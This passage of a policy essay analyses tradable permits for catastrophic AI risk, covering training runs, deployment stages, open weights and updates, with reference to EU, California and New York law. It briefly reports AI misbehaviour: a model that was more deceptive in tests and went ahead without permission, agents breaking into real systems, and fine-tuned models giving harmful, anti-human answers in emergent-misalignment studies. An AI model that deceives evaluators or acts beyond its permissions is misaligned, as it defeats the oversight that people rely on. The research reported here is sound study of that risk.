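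Christoph would enforce the rules with random audits and escalating penalties, to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors catch one hidden run in five, and hiding a run saves $10 million in permits, the penalty has to exceed $50 million. A fine that large may deter a solvent company, but it can't undo the risk of a run that nobody caught in time.

He would have the regulator auction permits and use the revenue for auditors, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. Countries could also recognise one another's audits so that developers wouldn't have to repeat them. He acknowledges that using compute is not itself harmful, that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run and that developers might divide their work to stay below the thresholds. Governments might also use the monitoring to watch private research. He argues that imperfect pricing is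 better than none, and compares the scheme to banking rules that require more capital against riskier loans and have similar problems.

### Evaluating a model that doesn't exist yet

Christoph's multiplier depends on evaluations, but there is no model to evaluate before a training run. He also wants the multiplier to reward deployment safeguards, which the developer may not build until months later. His article doesn't explain how to set the multiplier in time, but a regulator would have several options.

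One approach is to evaluate the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends audits that cover a developer's information security, internal use of models and decision-making, all of which an auditor can inspect before a run. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026. A finding like this could raise a multiplier.

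Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so an annual audit would be a weak basis for a multiplier that applied all year.

The regulator could instead base the multiplier on the company's previous model or a smaller version of the new one. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller ones to study how the models behaved and test its safeguards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. But a new model can be riskier than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and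 more inclined to go ahead without permission, so a multiplier based on the predecessor would have been too low.

Evaluators could also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said it would give them checkpoints, training data and other internal material as each assessment required. thezvi welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that it gives less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people working on its assessment for four months. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a candidate to succeed it, so a four-month evaluation might not set the multiplier until long after the run was over.

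Finally, the regulator could require extra permits at first and refund the excess once evaluators have assessed the risk. If the run requires 100 permits at a multiplier of 1, the developer might surrender 200 and get 120 back when evaluators settle on a multiplier of 0.8. This protects the cap while the risk is uncertain and gives the developer a reason to cooperate with evaluators. But the developer has to find the extra permits until the refund, which would be hard for a small company when permits are scarce.

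A workable scheme would probably combine several of these methods. An audit of the company could set a high multiplier for the start of the run, and tests of checkpoints could lower it for later stages. The refund should depend mainly on how well the company contained and monitored the model, which its records can show.

### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 operations. They must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that the model will cross it (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing resources in advance.

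A developer's duty to notify can arise before training begins, but the developer can give notice after training has started. A company that approves a plan for 4 × 10^25 operations on 1 March and starts training the next day would comply if it gave notice on 15 March. A permit regulator could use the same trigger, but would have to require developers to surrender permits before training starts.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under the preamble, this covers all the computing a developer uses to improve a model's abilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 to generate data and 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. No single activity crosses the threshold, but the model crosses it because the total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos find it unclear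 whether every small amount of fine-tuning counts.

The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, while no known model exceeded the American order's threshold of 10^26. The Commission can change the EU's threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

### Four ways below a threshold

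Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could build a capable model while staying below a compute threshold and suggest how regulators could count each one.

| Method | What the developer does | Suggested counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Uses existing models to help train a new one | Allow for savings of up to about tenfold |
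| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Allow for savings of 20 to 76 percent |
| Extra inference | Uses more computing for each answer | Allow for roughly 100-fold savings in training when inference rises 100- to 1,000-fold |

The 15 percent rule is meant to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is only called fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that 14.4 percent more training compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, which they treat as the smallest reliable improvement, and they round the compute figure up to 15 percent. They count all of a model's fine-tuning together, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting it into small batches.

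However, a percentage threshold exempts a lot of fine-tuning when the model is large. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would exempt up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite evidence that one training method can greatly improve a model using only 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute.

A permit market could avoid some of these problems by counting every operation, with no threshold. At the earlier factor of 25, a developer would then owe 30 permits for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, whether it performed them in one run or three. Splitting a run or moving work into fine-tuning would not reduce the number of permits owed. But many small companies and universities would each owe a few permits, so a regulator might exempt developers whose combined training in a year was small. The exemption should apply to a developer's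 total, because exempting each small run separately would again give developers a reason to split runs.

Counting every operation toward the permit requirement doesn't account for model reuse. In distillation, the most familiar form of reuse, a large "teacher" model produces examples that a smaller "student" learns from. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would need 5 permits. If distillation cut the compute by 90%, an equally capable model trained from scratch would need 50 permits.

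A regulator could multiply the student's obligation by ten, but the right correction varies widely. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos present, distillation saved 60 percent of the compute, which would justify raising the obligation from 5 permits to 12.5. In another case, the student used a fiftieth of the compute, which would justify 250 permits. They note that such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the savings. The correction for model expansion also varies, from 1.25 to about 4.2 times the original count, because the savings range from 20 to 76 percent.

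Each such correction makes the operation count a better guide to what a model can do, but gives developers something else to dispute. Auditors can check how many operations a run used, but how many it would have used without a teacher model is a matter of opinion. A regulator should therefore use a few broad corrections and rely on capability tests for what they miss.

Extra inference requires no additional training, and a developer can decide to use it after the run, so the declaration would not reveal it. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider inference when they calculate thresholds, but a permit regulator could handle it better by charging for the model's use.

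### Reporting and surrender by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so a regulator could make the cloud companies responsible for permits. Egan and Heim proposed a more limited scheme, modelled on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Cloud companies would keep records, verify who their largest customers were and report those that matched a high-risk profile. They could also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government that has allowed a chip to be exported can't take it back.

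In a permit market, a cloud company could refuse to start a large training job until the developer showed that it had surrendered its permits. The developer would still be responsible for surrendering them, and the cloud company would check that it had. This would work even for a new developer that the regulator had never heard of.

Alternatively, the cloud company could surrender the permits itself and add their cost to the bill, as a fuel supplier does. For the run that needs 100 permits, it would add $10 million to a computing bill of about $280 million. But the cloud company may not know how carefully a customer contains its models. Like the dairy processor, it would charge every customer the same rate unless the regulator told it each customer's multiplier.

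Splitting a run to evade the rules is also easier if the cloud company owes the permits. A developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers, and each would see only a job of 4 × 10^25. Egan and Heim recognise that providers would have to work with one another and the government to prevent evasion. If the developer owes the permits, the regulator can add up the providers' reports and compare the total with what the developer declared.

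The largest developers may own their data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that the rules could extend to companies' in-house computing above the threshold, but say this needs more research. These developers would then be reporting on themselves, so the regulator would need its own inspectors. For these reasons, the duty to surrender permits should stay with the developer, and cloud companies should report and check.

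A regulator could also limit the supply of computing power. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, nations use cap-and-trade to limit growth in computing power to one doubling a year, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that nations might extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips under the plan if production of those chips looks likely to double. On these accounts, the cap applies to total growth in computing power, not to particular training runs. It could slow training, but a company that already had enough chips could use them for a dangerous run without surrendering any more permits.

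### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a different control at the same point: developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The nuclear and aviation industries use them. OpenAI describes them as an aspiration and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

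Under OpenAI's guidelines, a safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another employee then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a problem that undermines the safety case.

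The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing its releases.

A safety case could help a regulator decide how many permits a training run requires, because it would describe the containment and monitoring that determine much of the run's risk. A company that expected a model to earn $1 billion could afford 2,000 permits at $100,000 each, which would allow it to impose a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe with a single run. A market tends to allocate permits to the company that expects the largest profit, even if that company is careless. A regulator that also required a convincing safety case could forbid the run even if the company had bought enough permits.

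However, safety cases don't limit total risk, and neither does a monthly ceiling on each company. If a regulator accepted any run with a risk of up to 100 millionths, a cap of 1,000 permits would still limit developers to ten runs at the maximum risk. Because safety cases limit the risk of each run and the cap limits the total, a regulator could reasonably require both.

OpenAI's vetoes also belong to its own executives, who have commercial reasons to let a run continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that outside assessors review the safety case before training begins. It also suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they do with rocket launches.

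OpenAI later proposed rules for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. At each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which indicates how well the model predicts text. A permit regulator could collect an instalment of permits at each threshold, but OpenAI hasn't specified where the thresholds would be or what developers would have to show.

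### How much of a model's risk to charge for

The main argument for requiring permits for a training run is that no later obligation can prevent a developer from taking the risk of training. There would also be few companies to supervise. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated that regulators needed to watch 5 to 10 companies, each carrying out one or two frontier runs a year, which implies at most 20 declarations a year. Companies now carry out large reinforcement-learning runs more often, so there would probably be more declarations. Even several hundred would be manageable compared with the roughly 11,000 or more installations that a carbon regulator may have to cover.

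Companies could try to avoid the obligation by training abroad. A regulator could respond as California does with imported electricity, by requiring permits for a foreign model's training when a company first brings the model into the country. Developers who wanted access to the market would still have an incentive to train carefully, but the regulator would receive the permits only after the developer had taken the training risk.

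The most serious objection to the broad version of the duty is that it requires permits in advance for everything a model might do. Nobody knows before training how capable the model will be, how well it will behave or whether the company will release it. In the earlier example, the developer would surrender 250 permits at the start. If it cancelled the model straight after training, as OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release, it would have surrendered permits for months of service that never took place.

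Like the charge on sulphur in coal, the broad duty would also fail to reward later safety work. If a better filter cut the hosted service's risk from 12 millionths a month to 4, it would prevent 96 millionths of risk over the year, worth $9.6 million in permits. A developer that had already surrendered those permits would save nothing unless the regulator refunded them.

To calculate that refund, the regulator would have to measure how dangerous the service was with the filter in place. If it can do that, it can require permits for the service directly instead of guessing the risk before training and correcting the guess afterwards. Permits surrendered for a training run should therefore cover only the risk of training, and later obligations should cover the risks of holding and using the model.

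## Permits surrendered for deployment

The main advantage of requiring permits for deployment is that evaluators can test the actual model and its safeguards, so the regulator no longer has to rely on forecasts. The duty would cover the risks that remain after training, from storing the weights to publishing them. But developers usually put a model into use in stages, and the regulator has to decide which stage counts as deployment.

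### Four moments when deployment could begin

The duty to surrender permits for deployment could start as early as first internal use, when staff begin to rely on the model for ordinary work. In the earlier example of a model with a lifetime risk of 250 millionths, the duty would then cover 210 millionths, all but the 40 from training. The date of first use is hard to establish, though, because an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug may be testing it, using it or both, and nobody outside the company sees it happen.

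The next candidate is a limited preview, in which selected outside customers get access. Contracts and invoices can prove when a preview began. But this trigger would leave out any earlier internal use.

The start of public service has the clearest date, because the company announces it. In the example, a duty to surrender permits from then would cover 156 of the 250 millionths, made up of 144 for the service and 12 for the risk of theft while the service ran. A company could also postpone the duty by calling its service a preview, no matter how many customers it had.

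Publication of open weights is just as easy to date, but developers never publish the weights of many models. If publication were the only trigger, developers would surrender no permits for models they offer only as hosted services. They would also surrender none if a model's weights were stolen, although stolen weights might spread as widely as published ones.

A regulator could require permits for each stage at its own rate instead of choosing only one of these moments. A dispute about a date would then matter less. If a developer misreported one month of internal use as testing, it would avoid surrendering 8 permits in the example, rather than the permits for the model's whole life.

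### How California and New York define deployment

Two American states have already had to define deployment, although neither requires permits. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), brought it closer to California's law. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

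AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text (2026) also define "deploy" in the same words. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

Under this definition, offering a model to the public or releasing its weights openly is deployment, but using it internally isn't. A preview could count as deployment or evaluation. If 50 companies try a model on their own work and report its faults to the developer, they are both using and evaluating it, and the developer can argue about which purpose is the main one. At present, the classification mostly affects when the developer has to publish a report about the model. If it also determined whether the developer owed permits, developers would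 probably classify many more previews as evaluations.

California's and New York's laws both mention internal use without defining it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how they review a model's risks before they deploy it or use it "extensively internally". They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, but New York requires the regulator's agreement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. A company that began using a model internally the day after sending one summary might not have to report that use for three months. That may be soon enough for reporting, but it is too late if permits must be surrendered before the use begins.

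Another New York provision would suit a permit market better. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The word "operate" could cover internal use without requiring anyone to decide when testing ends. But the penalty for having no statement is $1,000 a day, or about $30,000 a month. If a service needed 4 permits a month at the assumed price of $100,000 each, a company facing only this penalty would save about $370,000 a month by not surrendering them.

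### A model that would owe nothing at release

If the duty to surrender permits began at release, OpenAI would have needed none for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it trained and tested but shelved in September 2026. Under the California and New York definitions, testing a model isn't deploying it, even if outsiders do the testing.

OpenAI should surrender no permits for the risk of public use, because the public never got the model. A release charge would also have favoured OpenAI's decision to shelve it. The model tended to go ahead without permission, so it should have had a high risk factor, which would have made releasing it expensive compared with shelving it.

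But OpenAI had already taken the risk of training and testing the model, and agents running other models had broken into real systems at that stage. At the rates in the earlier example, a developer in this position would owe 40 permits for training, 1 for each month it kept the weights, and 8 more for each month its staff used the model. It would owe none of these if permits were required only for a release.

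### Charging once, every month or by use

For a hosted service, a regulator could collect all the permits at release, collect some every month, or charge according to use. Each method multiplies a hazard rate, h, by a measure of exposure:

one surrender at release = h × expected months of service

monthly surrender = h × 1 month, for each month the service runs

charge per use = (h ÷ normal monthly use) × actual use

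Suppose a service has a hazard rate of 4 millionths a month. Its developer expects it to run for 24 months and to process 2 trillion tokens in a normal month, so the charge per use is 2 permits per trillion tokens. The methods then give these totals:

| What happens | One surrender at release | Monthly surrender | Charge per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service runs as planned | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| The developer withdraws it after 10 months | 96 | 40 | 40 |
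| Use doubles for the second year | 96 | 96 | 144 |
| A new safeguard cuts the rate to 1 for the second year | 96 | 60 | 60 |

A single surrender is simple, but afterwards the developer saves nothing by making the service safer or closing it early. It can also keep the model running after 24 months without surrendering any more permits. The regulator could correct both problems with refunds and extra charges, but it would then have to keep monthly records anyway.

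Monthly surrender works well for a hosted service because the regulator can demand the permits before each month begins and close the service if the developer doesn't surrender them. If the permit price rose from $100,000 to $500,000, the monthly bill for a service that needs four permits would rise from $400,000 to $2 million, and the developer might close it even though customers relied on it. A cap is supposed to have this effect when risk has to fall, but customers would want more than a few days' notice. The developer could protect them by buying permits in advance and banking them.

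Whether a charge per use is more accurate depends on how risk grows with use. Loss-of-control risk may rise roughly in proportion to use, because every run gives an agent another chance to act outside its limits. Misuse risk doesn't, because an attacker may need only one account, and a million more honest customers don't bring a proportional number of attackers. The risk of theft hardly depends on use.

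A regulator could combine a fixed monthly charge with one that varies with use. If the charge were 1 permit a month plus 1.5 per trillion tokens, the service would still owe 4 permits at normal use. If use doubled, it would owe 7, compared with 4 under a flat monthly charge and 8 under a charge based only on use. The token count would need the same protection against false reporting as any other measure of use.

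Charging more for dangerous requests than for harmless ones would be even more precise, but someone would have to inspect customers' requests. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. A regulator could avoid much of this monitoring by setting different rates for different types of account, such as one for the general public and another for vetted laboratories whose accounts have fewer restrictions.

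A cloud company may run another company's model for its own customers. It then keeps the usage records and can switch the service off, so it would make sense for the cloud company to owe the monthly permits and for the developer to owe those for its own internal use. As with training runs, a cloud company that only rents out servers should report its customers' activity rather than owe permits for it.

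### Paying in advance for open weights

Monthly surrender fails once a developer publishes the weights. At 4 permits a month, a hosted model costs $400,000 a month to cover, and a developer that closes the service after ten months has surrendered 40 permits. If the developer publishes the weights instead and people are likely to use them for 60 months, it should surrender all the permits at publication:

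4 permits a month × 60 months = 240 permits

The 240 permits cost $24 million at the assumed price. The developer has to surrender them all before publishing the weights, because a regulator can't undo the risk by ordering everyone who downloaded the model to stop using it. If the developer could instead surrender 4 permits a month and went bankrupt after six months, it would have surrendered only 24, and people would go on using the model with 216 still owed. Collecting the permits first also lets a developer that can't afford them keep the weights private.

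A bank guarantee could protect the regulator if a developer went bankrupt, but the permits would still have to come out of some year's cap. If the cap is 1,000 permits a year, surrendering 240 at once uses 24 percent of one year's cap for risk spread over five years. The regulator could instead issue permits dated for future years and require 48 from each of the next five. The American sulphur dioxide program similarly auctioned some allowances seven years before companies could use them.

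The 60-month figure is open to dispute. The developer should owe 96 permits if users abandon the model for better ones after two years, but 480 if they use it for ten. Nobody can settle this later by counting copies, because people can run the model on their own computers without telling anyone.

The rate of 4 permits a month is also hard to defend, because it is unlikely to stay constant. If it halved every year as people moved to newer models or society's defences improved, five years of use would require 93 permits. The rate could also rise, because users can give an old model new tools, fine-tune it or run it on cheaper chips. If it doubled every year, the same five years would require 1,488 permits. Even the starting rate may be too low, because people who download the weights can run them without the hosted service's filter.

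California's law limits when a developer can argue that its model adds little danger because people can already download a similar one. The law excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, but only if the other source isn't itself a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A permit regulator could adopt the same rule, so that developers couldn't release a series of slightly more dangerous models and claim that each one adds no risk. The rule might overstate the risk of a model that really does add none.

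Another strong objection concerns the size of the bill. A company that hosts a model collects revenue to pay for its permits, while a university or small company that publishes one may earn nothing from it. Other people get most of the benefits, including cheaper software and research that needs access to the weights. A charge based only on risk could therefore stop developers from publishing some models whose benefits outweigh their dangers. A government could support such a model by buying the developer's permits. An exemption would cost the government less, but it would allow 240 millionths of risk outside the cap.

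The regulator can't enforce any of this against a developer that publishes weights abroad and has no business in the country. It could reserve part of the cap for such developers' models and issue fewer permits to everyone else. But it would have to guess how many permits to hold back, and domestic developers would be restricted because of risks they hadn't created.

### A cap on inference to save energy

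Bornstein and Bedi's cap on the power that companies use for customer inference is the most detailed proposal for tradable allowances at the deployment stage. Each company would receive free allowances by this formula:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company uses. The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

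A company divides its allowances by its own power use per operation to find how many operations they cover. If it uses only half the benchmark power per operation, it can perform twice as many operations as were assumed in the formula, or sell half its allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model performs fewer operations under the scheme than without it. The company loses 1/x^k through imperfect performance when it uses x operations, where k describes how quickly performance improves with computing. It also pays a for each operation. Without allowances, it does best with:

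x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances trade at a price of b per operation, its best choice is:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second figure is always lower, because each operation now costs a + b instead of a. With k = 1 and a and b both at 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1. A company with spare allowances makes the same cut, because it can't sell the allowances it uses.

Bornstein and Bedi assume the price b instead of deriving it from a cap, so their proof shows only that a positive price reduces computing, as a tax would. The proof also treats a company's free allowances as fixed, although the formula gives a company more allowances when its output grows. If every company doubled its operations and the benchmark didn't change, the regulator would eventually issue twice as many allowances. A cap on catastrophic risk can't work like that, because the permitted risk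 would rise whenever AI became more popular.

The scheme targets efficiency and emissions rather than catastrophic risk. A company that switches to chips using half the power can run twice as many agents with the same allowances, even though the agents are no safer. The scheme also leaves out companies' internal use of AI, because it counts only the computing that serves customers.

Bornstein and Bedi also suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model caused no safety problems within a set period. This might discourage common accidents, but it would hardly affect a developer's decisions about rare catastrophes. If a model had a 0.0003 chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer's expected loss on a $100 million deposit would be only $30,000, while the 300 permits for the same risk would cost $30 million.

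### Risk limits for rocket launches

American regulators already calculate risk before another kind of irreversible event, the launch of a commercial rocket. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses these launches, adopted rules in 2020 that limit the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to one in 10,000 per launch. The rules also cap the risk to each individual at one in a million.

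In simplified form, the expected number of casualties is the chance of a failure multiplied by the average number of people it would hurt. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing near populated land, and such a failure would cause an average of 0.004 casualties. The expected number is 0.02 × 0.004 = 0.00008, which is within the limit. An operator over the limit could choose a path farther from towns or improve the system that destroys a rocket when it goes off course.

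Rocket launches show that a government can base permission for a single event on a calculated risk. But rockets fail often enough to provide evidence of how likely a failure is, and engineers can work out where the debris would fall. There would be much less evidence for calculating the risk of publishing a model's weights. A launch is also over quickly, and the operator can destroy the rocket in flight, whereas a developer can't destroy every copy of a published model.

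The two rules also use different measures, since a permit covers a probability of catastrophe and the launch rule limits expected casualties. Both states' laws define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a permit covered a one-in-a-million chance of 50 casualties, it would represent 0.00005 expected casualties, or half the launch limit. Applying that limit to each AI release would allow at most 2 permits per release, and the open-weights example would exceed it by a factor of 120. For a catastrophe that killed 1,000 people, one permit would represent ten times the limit.

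Rocket launch licensing limits the risk from each launch but not the total risk from all launches. If 200 rockets a year flew at the maximum risk allowed per launch, the expected number of casualties would be 0.02 a year, and with 400 rockets it would be 0.04. As with training runs, a regulator could limit the risk from each AI release and also cap the total.

### Safeguards and staged access

Charging for deployment can reward safeguards that a charge on training would not. Suppose a developer tests its service with 1,000 vetted customers for three months, at 1 permit a month, before opening it to everyone. The test shows that people can easily get past the misuse filter, so the public service would need 12 permits a month. Fixing the filter would cost $2 million and lower that to 4. At $100,000 a permit, the developer would save $800,000 a month and recover the cost of the fix in two and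 a half months.

The developer needs only 3 permits for the preview, which lets it learn about the danger before exposing the public to it. If the regulator had required the developer to surrender permits on the first day of the preview for the whole life of the service, the regulator would have had to set the number without this evidence.

A regulator would need to record which safeguards and customers each rate was based on. *Certified Safe* proposes a "model deployment card" that would specify the legal conditions for deploying each model and the safety measures its developer must maintain afterwards. In a permit market, the card could also state the monthly rate for each form of access. A developer that opened a preview to the public without surrendering permits at the higher rate would then violate the card's conditions.

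Setting these rates takes time, and a developer with a finished model will want to release it quickly. The same problem arises under the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. A permit regulator that ran out of time could instead apply a high provisional rate, so that the release could go ahead without an unfinished assessment being treated as a favourable one.

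### The cost of waiting until release

A charge at release has the same weakness as one late in a training run, because the developer has already spent most of its money. Suppose six developers have each spent $280 million on computing to train a model, and each needs 48 permits for its first year of service. If only 200 permits remain, only four of the models can go into service. The other two developers will bid up the price of permits and press the government to issue more. Developers could avoid this by buying permits before training, but a rule that applies only at release doesn't require them to.

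Developers could also avoid the charge by keeping their models in-house. Suppose a company has enough chips to sell access to its model or use it for its own research, but not both. Selling access would earn $2 million a month and carry 4 millionths of risk. Internal use would be worth $1.8 million a month and carry 8 millionths, because staff would run the model with fewer restrictions. Without a charge, the company sells access. If selling access requires 4 permits a month at $100,000 each and internal use requires none, selling earns only $1.6 million after permits, so the company keeps the model for itself. The charge has doubled the risk, and the company surrenders no permits.

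This shift to internal use is a form of leakage, and it would also leave outsiders knowing less about the most capable models. The remedy is to set a separate permit rate for internal use. If internal use requires 8 permits a month, it is worth only $1 million after the cost of the permits, and the company goes back to selling access.

Public use might still warrant the higher rate in other cases, since far more people could misuse the model. A regulator shouldn't assume that release always makes a model more dangerous, or that it always makes it less so. It should let companies test a model briefly in a contained setting without surrendering additional permits each month, provided that the permits for training cover such tests. The monthly duty to surrender permits should begin once staff give the model real work or access to the company's systems.

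Since internal use brings in no revenue, auditors would need records of which models staff were running and what access those models had. New York legislators have proposed a second version of the RAISE Act that might provide some of these records. It would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that regulators would get more authority to examine how companies develop models. The proposed fines are up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Even the maximum fine for one day would exceed the $800,000 a company would save by operating a model for a month without its 8 permits.

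## Permits surrendered for each fine-tune and update

A hosted model's monthly permit rate is based on the version that evaluators tested, but the developer may replace that version within weeks. If the new version is more dangerous, the old rate is too low. A regulator could therefore require developers to surrender permits whenever they fine-tune a model or change the system around it.

### Risk after the change minus risk before it

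An update should require permits only for the risk it adds. For a hosted service, that is:

permits for an update = (new monthly rate − old monthly rate) × months the new version runs

For a hosted service, an update is mostly a reason to revise the monthly permit rate. Suppose a service needs 4 permits a month, and its developer gives the model a tool for running programs on customers' computers. If the tool raises the rate to 6.5 and the service runs for another 12 months, the update requires 30 more permits. A developer that already surrenders permits monthly wouldn't have to surrender all 30 at once, because it would owe 6.5 a month from the day of the change.

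Evaluators have to compare versions in sequence, because changes can interact. The tool alone might add 2 permits a month, and a looser misuse filter alone might also add 2. Together they might add 7, because the old filter would have blocked the most dangerous uses of the tool. Evaluators who tested each change separately against the original model would count only 4. If they tested the tool first and then the looser filter on top of it, they would find increases of 2 and 5. Adding up changes in sequence always gives the difference between the last version and the first:

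(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀

Here r₀ is the original rate and rₙ is the rate after n updates.

The subtraction also assumes that the new version replaces the old one. If a developer keeps the old version available for some customers, the regulator has to rate both. With open weights, nobody can withdraw the original, so a safer version lowers the risk only if people switch to it.

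Many updates will change risk too little to measure. Suppose an agent tries to get around its restrictions in 1 test run per 1,000, and an update raises that to 1.1. Evaluators would need about 1.6 million runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If a regulator required a risk estimate for every update, it would often be charging developers for chance variation in the tests.

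### Five kinds of change

Updates fall into five kinds, and only one of them changes the model's weights.

| What changes | Example | Record an auditor could check | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training the model on a company's documents | Training logs and the new file of weights | Some, often under 1 percent of the original |
| System instructions | Rewriting the standing text that accompanies every request | Dated copies of the text | None |
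| Tools | Letting the model send email or run programs | Access permissions | None |
| Safeguards | Loosening a misuse filter | Filter settings and the share of requests it blocks | None for the main model |
| Reasoning budget | Letting the model work on a problem for hours instead of minutes | Token counts | None |

A rule that counted training operations would miss extra computing at the time of use. Ansari compared the European, American and British thresholds for training compute and found that none of them covers it. He also points out that developers can compress a capable model to run on consumer hardware. Compression may not make the model more capable, but it can let the model run on computers that no provider monitors.

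A regulator should rate the whole system that people use, meaning its weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and reasoning budget. The developer would keep a dated record of all five so that an auditor could reconstruct any earlier version.

### What experiments show about small fine-tunes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for eradicating humanity.

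The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20 percent on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

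Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each version then completed 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. The researchers ran the open models' training twice with different random settings, and only two of these models showed the effect both times. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

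Those random settings changed the results considerably. One of the two affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 3.06 points lower after insecure code than after secure code in one repetition and 4.42 points lower in the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was statistically significant in only one of the two repetitions. A regulator therefore couldn't determine an update's risk from the dataset and the number of training operations, and evaluators would have to test the resulting model.

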